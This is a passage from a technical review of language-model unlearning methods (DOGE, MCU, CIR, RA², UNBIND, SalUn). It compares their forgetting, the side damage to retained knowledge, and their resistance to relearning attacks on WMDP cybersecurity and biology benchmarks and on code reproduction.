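DOGE doubles the forget gradient along the difference-of-means direction. Sondej and colleagues found that this direction aligned at least 20 times more closely with high-variance components, which RepSelect damps, than with low-variance ones. The two methods therefore seem to treat the same part of the update in opposite ways.

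In the example with one strong direction and a hundred weak ones, suppose DOGE's direction is the strong one. Doubling the component along it gives a gain of 300 at a cost of 20,050. Scaling the update down to the common cost of 50.5 reduces the gain to 15, compared with 20 for gradient ascent and 101 for the update divided by variance. DOGE moves the update away from the optimum here because gradient ascent already puts too much of its step in the strong direction.

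The example assumes that retain text varies strongly along DOGE's direction, which no one has measured. A difference of means shows that two groups have different averages, but the retain set could still vary little along it. DOGE also computes its direction from 12 unusual forget examples and edits both retain and forget examples. The alignment figures come from ordinary averages over the forget and retain sets, and from different models than the one Wen and colleagues used.

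The RepSelect experiments did not include DOGE as a baseline, so the conflict is inferred from the two designs. The methods also aim at different results. Changing a model along a direction that separates two bodies of text on average may make it fail on one of them, as DOGE's cybersecurity result suggests, but such changes may also be the easiest for relearning to undo. Running DOGE with and without the top components in its direction, under the same disruption limit and with a relearning test, would settle much of this.

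### Separate evidence from minor components

A different group reached a similar diagnosis a month earlier in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026). They measured how far each MLP's output moved along each principal component during unlearning, and how much of that movement relearning reversed. Gradient ascent mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Minor components changed less, and relearning reversed a smaller fraction of their change. The pattern also held for NPO, RMU and the CIR paper's loss on MLP outputs, and with anywhere from a quarter of the forget set to all of it.

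Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), puts the restriction into the loss. Let $P$ remove the mean direction and the top components from an MLP output $h$, and let $h_0$ be the original output. Applied to the MLP-output loss, MCU minimises

$$L = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{Ph\cdot Ph_0}{\lVert Ph_0\rVert^2}\right).$$

The gradient of this loss with respect to $h$ lies entirely in the minor components. This filters the output side of the update to the matrix that produces $h$, but not the input activation. The results for cybersecurity questions on Llama-3.1-8B are accuracies in percent.

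| Method | MMLU | Accuracy before relearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU with MCU | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| RMU with CIR | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 64.7 | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| MLP-output loss | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP-output loss with MCU | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| MLP-output loss with CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
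| MLP-output loss with CIR and MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

MCU alone lowers accuracy after relearning by only 0.7 and 3.8 points. This agrees with the CIR and RepSelect ablations, in which filtering one side of the update had less effect than filtering both. MCU lowers accuracy by another 7.2 and 5.6 points when added to CIR, which already filters both sides.

One reason for the extra gain may be that CIR alone has to push the rare part of an output far past zero before its loss stops. With MCU, the loss is computed only on the minor components and reaches zero once they are gone. The accuracies before relearning fit this explanation. CIR alone lowers accuracy to 20.2%, which is below chance, and adding MCU brings it back to 25.9%.

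*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* includes a control to test which band of components matters. The researchers kept CIR and the MLP-output loss and removed equal numbers of directions from three parts of the spectrum.

| Directions removed from the loss | Cybersecurity after relearning (32 directions) | Biology after relearning (8 directions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2 | 29.7 |
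| The mean and the top components | 31.6 | 26.4 |
| The next band of components | 36.9 | 29.3 |
| Random directions | 37.6 | 29.7 |

Forgetting lasted longer only when the top band was removed. Removing random directions is again a weak control. Removing the next band is a stronger one because that band consists of real components of the forget text, though they carry less variance than those in the top band.

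The researchers also checked that the gain doesn't come from stronger initial unlearning. They compared CIR with and without MCU at nearly equal accuracy before relearning, about 24% on cybersecurity and 23% on biology. Adding MCU reduced accuracy after relearning from 38.9% to 32.6% on cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% on biology.

The cybersecurity result is more robust than the biology result. With 2 to 32 directions removed, cybersecurity accuracy after relearning stayed between 31.3% and 33.3%, well below the 37.2% for CIR alone. Biology accuracy was 36.7% with two directions removed, which is worse than removing none, and 24.3% with four. The held-out fifth of the biology set has only about 29 questions, so one question changes accuracy by roughly three percentage points.

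Sharpness-aware minimisation can also make forgetting last, without selecting components or any direction in activation space. It trains a model so that small changes to its weights hardly affect the unlearning loss. Adding it to CIR and the MLP-output loss reduced cybersecurity accuracy after relearning to 28.5%, compared with 31.6% for MCU. On biology, MCU did better, with 26.4% against 31.4%. Sondej and colleagues found no benefit from combining the technique with NPO, as the answer probability after relearning was 15.6%, compared with 14.8% for NPO alone.

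## Experiments that vary the direction or the overlap

Most comparisons between unlearning methods change the loss, the layers, the retain data and the direction at once, so a better score rarely has a single explanation. Four studies from 2026 change fewer things. One varies how much a model's knowledge overlaps, one rotates the direction in which forget activations move, one separates detecting forget text from suppressing it, and one varies which weights unlearning can change.

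### Models trained with more or less overlap

Methods that filter updates assume that disruption comes from structure shared by forget and retain text. Earlier tests of this idea kept the model fixed and varied something else, such as the choice of examples. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) reports that all the algorithms tested did worse when forget and retain examples were more entangled in the model's embedding space. But the more entangled examples may also be harder to unlearn for other reasons.

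Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data and the algorithms fixed and varied the model. They trained six language models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. The forget set was biology articles, which make up 3.7% of the training tokens. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment were an "adjacent" set used only for evaluation, and the rest of Wikipedia was the retain set.

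The experiment used Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) to separate biology from other knowledge. SGTM reserves one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each layer for biology. Biology text updates only this reserved part. The reserved part is switched off for a random tenth of the other text, so the model learns to predict such text without it. The remaining text updates the whole model as usual. The six models used SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of their training steps.

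To measure the separation, Wybitul and colleagues averaged each text's final-layer activations over its tokens, scaled the result to unit length, and compared the biology vectors with the retain vectors. The separation increased with the amount of SGTM on three measures of distance. Most of the increase came between 40% and 60%, so the models form two groups. The separation between retain and adjacent text, which SGTM treats alike, also increased, but only a quarter to a third as much.

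They then applied weighted gradient ascent, weight divergence regularisation and RMU to every model, with four to six settings per method and five random seeds. Weighted gradient ascent is gradient difference with extra weight on tokens that the model predicts confidently. Weight divergence regularisation trains on retain text while pushing the weights away from their starting values. The comparison below is at the point where the loss on biology text has risen by 0.4.

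| Method | Retain damage in the most entangled model, relative to the most separated ones | Consistency across models |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times | The models fall into the same two groups |
| RMU | About 4 times | The model with 20% SGTM does as well as the separated group |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times | The standard errors overlap |

For gradient ascent, the algebra predicts this, because a step has less effect on tokens with less similar activations. Weight divergence regularisation doesn't use the forget gradient, which may be why the overlap affects it less. RMU's fourfold difference is between very small numbers, because RMU hardly raised the retain loss in any of the models. On adjacent text, which wasn't used in training, the ordering was the same for gradient ascent and weight divergence regularisation but unclear for RMU.

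Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they can't change entanglement alone. The most important confound is probably where the models store biology knowledge, because SGTM pushes it into a small part of each layer in the separated models. The models also start from different losses, and a rise of 0.4 may remove a larger share of the biology knowledge in one model than in another. Finally, the measurements come from the final layer, but the algebra concerns the inputs and output gradients of the matrices that unlearning changes.

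Even if overlap is the cause, the experiment supports the premise of CIR and RepSelect but does not test either method, because SGTM separates knowledge while the model is learning it, whereas their filters have to work on a model in which the knowledge is already mixed.

### Pulling forget activations towards retain text, or away from it

RMU moves a model's activations on forget data to an arbitrary point. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ask whether the choice of point matters once the model no longer gives the answers it was meant to forget. They focus on harmless questions close to the forgotten subject, which ordinary benchmarks rarely include.

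Two of the tests modify MMLU questions. Perturbed MMLU replaces one wrong option with a term from the forget domain, so a question about scar tissue might list "SARS-CoV-2" as an option. The other test puts a complete WMDP question and its answer before an unrelated MMLU question. The correct answer to the MMLU question stays the same in both tests.

RA², short for Retain-Anchored Attraction, keeps a store of 5,000 "anchors", which are vectors that summarise retain activations at one layer. For each forget token it finds the nearest few anchors $r_j$ (three on Zephyr-7B), gives them weights $\alpha_j$ according to their similarity, and minimises

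$$\lambda\sum_j \alpha_j\,\big(1-\cos(h, r_j)\big).$$

A second loss keeps the activations of retain text at the next layer where they were. A negative $\lambda$ turns attraction into repulsion and leaves everything else in place. The sweep over $\lambda$ on Zephyr-7B gave these accuracies:

| $\lambda$ | WMDP | MMLU | Perturbed MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.0133 | 29.2 | 57.4 | 24.7 | 24.8 |
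| −0.0067 | 28.3 | 57.2 | 24.8 | 25.5 |
| −0.0033 | 29.3 | 57.2 | 30.5 | 26.7 |
| 0 | 53.9 | 58.9 | 61.1 | 55.8 |
| +0.0067 | 49.7 | 57.9 | 60.1 | 53.9 |
| +0.0100 | 30.6 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 44.6 |
| +0.0133 | 28.1 | 56.1 | 54.7 | 32.6 |

The two signs give nearly the same scores on ordinary MMLU. But on perturbed MMLU, repulsion lowers the model's accuracy to chance, while attraction lowers it by only a few points.

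Ling and colleagues write that repulsion causes stronger forgetting. At equal strength, this holds up to $\lambda=\pm0.01$, where the gap is already small, with WMDP accuracy at 29.3% for repulsion and 30.6% for attraction. At $\pm0.0133$, attraction causes more forgetting than repulsion does at any strength tested. Repulsion clearly works with less force, since even its weakest setting lowers WMDP accuracy to 29%, while attraction of the same strength leaves it at 53%.

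It is therefore fairer to compare runs that forget equally. The runs at −0.0067 and +0.0133 differ by only 0.2 points on WMDP but by 30 points on perturbed MMLU. The gap is 7 points when a WMDP question comes first. Strength alone can't explain these gaps.

The second sweep fixes the strength and rotates the target. Let $a$ be the unit vector towards the nearby anchors and $b$ a random unit vector orthogonal to it. The target direction is

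$$t(\varphi) = \cos\varphi\; a + \sin\varphi\; b,$$

so 0° is attraction and 180° is repulsion. Each cell below gives the result for the positive angle and then for the negative one.

| Angle | WMDP | Perturbed MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 30.6 | 57.2 | 44.6 |
| ±30° | 29.1 / 29.7 | 56.8 / 55.1 | 33.8 / 34.6 |
| ±60° | 29.7 / 30.9 | 55.7 / 53.9 | 28.3 / 34.6 |
| ±90° | 28.5 / 28.8 | 46.7 / 30.3 | 24.0 / 23.5 |
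| ±120° | 27.8 / 27.0 | 32.4 / 24.1 | 25.2 / 24.9 |
| ±150° | 29.4 / 27.6 | 27.3 / 23.9 | 23.7 / 25.2 |
| 180° | 29.3 | 24.9 | 25.9 |

Accuracy on ordinary MMLU stays at about 57% at every angle, and WMDP accuracy varies by less than four points. A rotation of 30° already lowers accuracy on MMLU questions that follow a WMDP question by about ten points, while accuracy on perturbed MMLU stays steady up to 60° and then drops.

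The row at ±90° gives a sense of the noise. The targets there are a random direction and its opposite, and there is no reason to expect either to score higher, yet perturbed MMLU is 46.7% for one and 30.3% for the other. With one score per angle, the values between the two ends could easily shift by that much. The difference between attraction and repulsion is twice as large and recurs at several strengths.

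### Why the destination might matter

Ling and colleagues explain the result with local geometry. Around a forget activation $u$, take the nearby retain activations and fit a flat patch through them, with mean $\mu$ and a few directions along which they vary. Let $N$ be the projection that removes those directions. Then

$$D(u) = \lVert N(u-\mu)\rVert^2$$

is the squared distance from $u$ to the patch. Later layers learned to process activations like those on the patch, so an activation far from it may be useless to them.

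If $u$ starts on the patch, a step $\Delta$ raises $D$ by $\lVert N\Delta\rVert^2$. Gradient ascent and NPO take their step from the prediction loss and RMU takes its step towards a random vector, and nothing in these losses keeps $N\Delta$ small. For a random vector it is almost sure to be large. With 4,096 dimensions and a patch of, say, 50, about 99% of the vector's squared length points off the patch. An attraction step instead moves $u$ a fraction $\gamma$ of the way to the weighted mean of its anchors. If that mean lies within $\delta$ of the patch, the new activation $u^+$ satisfies

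$$\sqrt{D(u^+)} \le (1-\gamma)\sqrt{D(u)} + \gamma\,\delta .$$

This can also affect a harmless question, because its activations partly resemble those of forget text. In one example, a question about which pigment makes plants green follows a note that it belongs to a biosecurity review. The RMU model answered correctly without the note but wrote "This is a saaaa" with it. The RA² model still named chlorophyll when the note was included.

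The inequality covers only one step with fixed neighbours, and the evidence is based on accuracy, not measured distance from the patch. One of the paper's comparisons also fits the theory poorly. NPO is in the group predicted to do harm, but it scored 45.3% on MMLU after unlearning a WMDP question, while RA² scored 41.8% at nearly the same level of forgetting. RA² did better on perturbed MMLU, with 56.7% to NPO's 54.5%. So an update that ignores the patch can still preserve accuracy on nearby questions, at least on one test.

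The sweep also doesn't show that repulsion causes gradient ascent's problems. "Repulsion" means moving away from retain anchors, which gradient ascent isn't designed to do. The closest evidence is a run that added RA²'s two losses to gradient ascent. WMDP accuracy fell from 31.6% to 28.4%, ordinary MMLU rose from 36.9% to 57.0%, and perturbed MMLU rose from 33.2% to 57.3%. The improvement is large, but one of the two losses is a retain loss, and the run doesn't separate its effect from the anchors' effect.

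Averaged over ten seeds on Zephyr-7B, RA² scored 56.9% on perturbed MMLU, compared with 52.6% for RMU, and 42.2% on MMLU after a WMDP question, compared with 29.5% for RMU. RMU forgot roughly two points more. The experiments cover models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and don't test relearning. A relearning test could be useful because attraction moves forget activations into regions that ordinary text also uses, and relearning on ordinary text might easily reverse such changes.

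### A direction that detects and a direction that controls

DOGE assumes that the direction that distinguishes forget text is also the right one to push along. Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) argue in *UNBIND* that these are separate roles, and they compute a vector for each. Like Nullify, their UNBIND method leaves all the weights unchanged. It edits the activations in one layer of a code model at inference.

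The detecting direction compares forget and retain activations. With $\mu_F$ and $\mu_R$ for the means and $\Sigma_F$ and $\Sigma_R$ for the covariance matrices, it is

$$w \propto (\Sigma_F+\Sigma_R+\epsilon I)^{-1}(\mu_F-\mu_R),$$

where $\epsilon I$ is a small term that stabilises the inverse. This is the Fisher discriminant, a difference of means that gives less weight to directions along which activations vary widely anyway. A token's detector score is $s(h)=\max(w\cdot h - w\cdot\mu_R,\,0)$.

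Nothing in $w$ refers to the model's predictions. For the controlling direction, let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the next target token with respect to the activation $h$. Suppose the edit reduces $h$ along some unit vector $u$:

$$\delta h = -\eta\,(u\cdot h)\,u .$$

To first order the loss changes by $g\cdot\delta h$, and averaging over $n$ forget tokens gives

$$\delta L \approx -\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i (u\cdot h_i)(g_i\cdot u) = -\eta\,u^{\top}A\,u, \qquad A=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i\big(h_i g_i^{\top}+g_i h_i^{\top}\big).$$

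The loss on the target tokens rises most when $u^{\top}Au$ is as small as possible, so the controlling direction $v$ is the eigenvector of $A$ with the smallest eigenvalue. During generation, any token whose score reaches a threshold $\tau$ has its activation changed to

$$\tilde h = h - \kappa\, s(h)\, v ,$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength. A separate calculation chooses the sign of $v$ so that the edit raises the target loss.

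A two-dimensional example shows how a direction can distinguish forget activations from retain activations without affecting the model's output. Let forget activations be $(4,1)$ and retain activations be $(0,1)$, and let the gradient of the target loss be $(0,-2)$. The gradient's first component is zero because later layers use only the second coordinate to predict the next token.

| Direction $u$ | Separates forget from retain | Rise in loss under $\delta h$ | Rise in loss per unit of movement |
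|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (1, 0) | Completely | 0 | 0 |
| Second coordinate, (0, 1) | Not at all | $2\eta$ | 2 |
| UNBIND's $v$, (0.62, 0.79) | Partly | $5.1\eta$ | 1.6 |

The difference of means identifies every forget token, but moving activations along it doesn't change the prediction. This can happen because the direction depends on where two groups of activations lie, while the loss depends on how later layers use them. The gradient's component along DOGE's direction may likewise be close to zero, in which case doubling it has little effect.

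The last column suggests a possible improvement to UNBIND. The eigenvector is the best direction for an edit whose length depends on $u\cdot h$, but the detector sets the length of UNBIND's edit. For such an edit, the best direction to first order is the average gradient, weighted by the detector score. Shan and colleagues compute the projection of this average onto $v$ but use only the sign of that projection.

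### What the two directions contribute

Shan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and CodeLlama-7B on 300 Python examples to forget and 8,280 to retain, drawn from one of two code collections. They measured reproduction with BLEU, which scores overlap in short token sequences on a scale from 0 to 1, and general ability with two sets of programming problems. The results for Qwen on the CodeSearchNet collection are typical.

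| Model | BLEU on forget code | HumanEval+ problems solved (of 164) | MBPP+ problems solved (of 378) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.485 | 78 | 225 |
| Retrained without the forget code | 0.091 | 71 | 227 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.303 | 79 | 225 |
| UNBIND | 0.004 | 76 | 219 |

UNBIND almost completely stops the model from reproducing the code, and the overlap is much lower than for a model that never saw the code. Up to 30 attempts per program extracted an exact run of at least 50 tokens from 201 of the 300 programs before unlearning and from none with UNBIND. But the 300 programs include those used to build the detector, so these scores don't show how well the detector would recognise other code of the same kind.

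UNBIND uses $w$ to detect tokens and applies $v$ to them. The two directions were only weakly aligned at every layer. In ablations that used $w$ for both jobs, the models could still reproduce more of the forget code in all four combinations of model and collection. When $v$ was applied to every token, without the detector, the models solved no MBPP+ problems in three combinations and 37 in the fourth. Most of UNBIND's selectivity therefore comes from the choice of tokens.

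Replacing the Fisher detector with a plain difference of means reduced reproduction further, but raised perplexity on retain code from 1.7–3.0 to 10–220. The difference of means was therefore a poor detector here, which the two-dimensional example doesn't predict. Shan and colleagues explain that individual activations can vary so much along this direction that some retain tokens score like forget tokens. Longer edits may also contribute, because the detector's score sets their length and activations spread more widely along the difference of means. The ablations don't test the difference of means as the controlling direction, so the claim that it may detect without controlling rests on the algebra and the result for $w$.

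UNBIND changes no weights, but the distinction between detection and control also applies to methods that do. In the update $g\,a^{\top}$, the input side $a$ handles detection and the output side $g$ handles control. LUNAR's exact solution $r\,q^{\top}$ has the same two parts, and its $q$ is an inverse second-moment matrix times a sum of forget activations, much like a Fisher detector. This division might help explain why CIR and RepSelect gain much more from filtering both sides than from filtering one.

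### Choosing weights instead of directions

Some unlearning methods restrict an update to selected weights. SalUn, the best known, changes only the weights with the largest forget gradients. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that selection has any effect. It compared SalUn's mask with a random mask of the same size and with no mask, keeping the loss, learning rate and number of epochs the same.

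The setting is far from language models, since the network is an image classifier, ResNet-18, and the task is to forget one class of images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The loss acts on the network's outputs, training it to give random wrong labels to the images it should forget. Only the evaluation concerns representations, measuring how well someone could still recover the forgotten class from the network's internal activations.

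All three conditions left the class equally recoverable, within the margins of an equivalence test. On CIFAR-10, one of the recovery measures was about 52 percentage points higher than for a network retrained without the class. On CIFAR-100, the same measure was close to the retrained network's, but only because retraining did little to erase such fine-grained classes.

Habbati and colleagues trace the masks' equivalence to the gradient. Before any mask is applied, about 92% of the gradient's squared norm on CIFAR-10 is in the last layers, so every mask ends up changing mostly those layers. SalUn's masks for different classes also overlapped heavily, which suggests that they pick out generally sensitive weights. When they trained only the earlier layers, the network still forgot the class in its outputs, but a linear classifier could still separate that class from the others. Gradient concentration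 may therefore explain why the masks are equivalent, but it can't explain why the information survives.

Part of the result follows from arithmetic and should hold for any network. On average, a random mask that keeps half of the weights halves both the forget gradient's inner product with itself and its inner product with a retain gradient, so the ratio of damage to forgetting doesn't change. To improve that ratio, a mask has to choose weights by their effect on retained text, and SalUn's criterion uses only the forget gradient.

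This may be why the result differs from Sondej and Yang's experiment with capital cities. Their mask on single weights helped, but they chose the weights using a control fact that represented knowledge to keep. Masking whole rows and columns helped far more, and the image experiment did not test this. Its negative result is therefore weak evidence against filters on directions, which remove the same component from the update at every weight in a matrix.

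Habbati and colleagues suggest that lasting removal needs a loss that acts directly on representations. Their experiment doesn't test this, because no condition used such a loss. The evidence from language models is mixed. RMU uses this kind of loss, yet in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* relearning undid most of the forgetting it had produced on cybersecurity questions.
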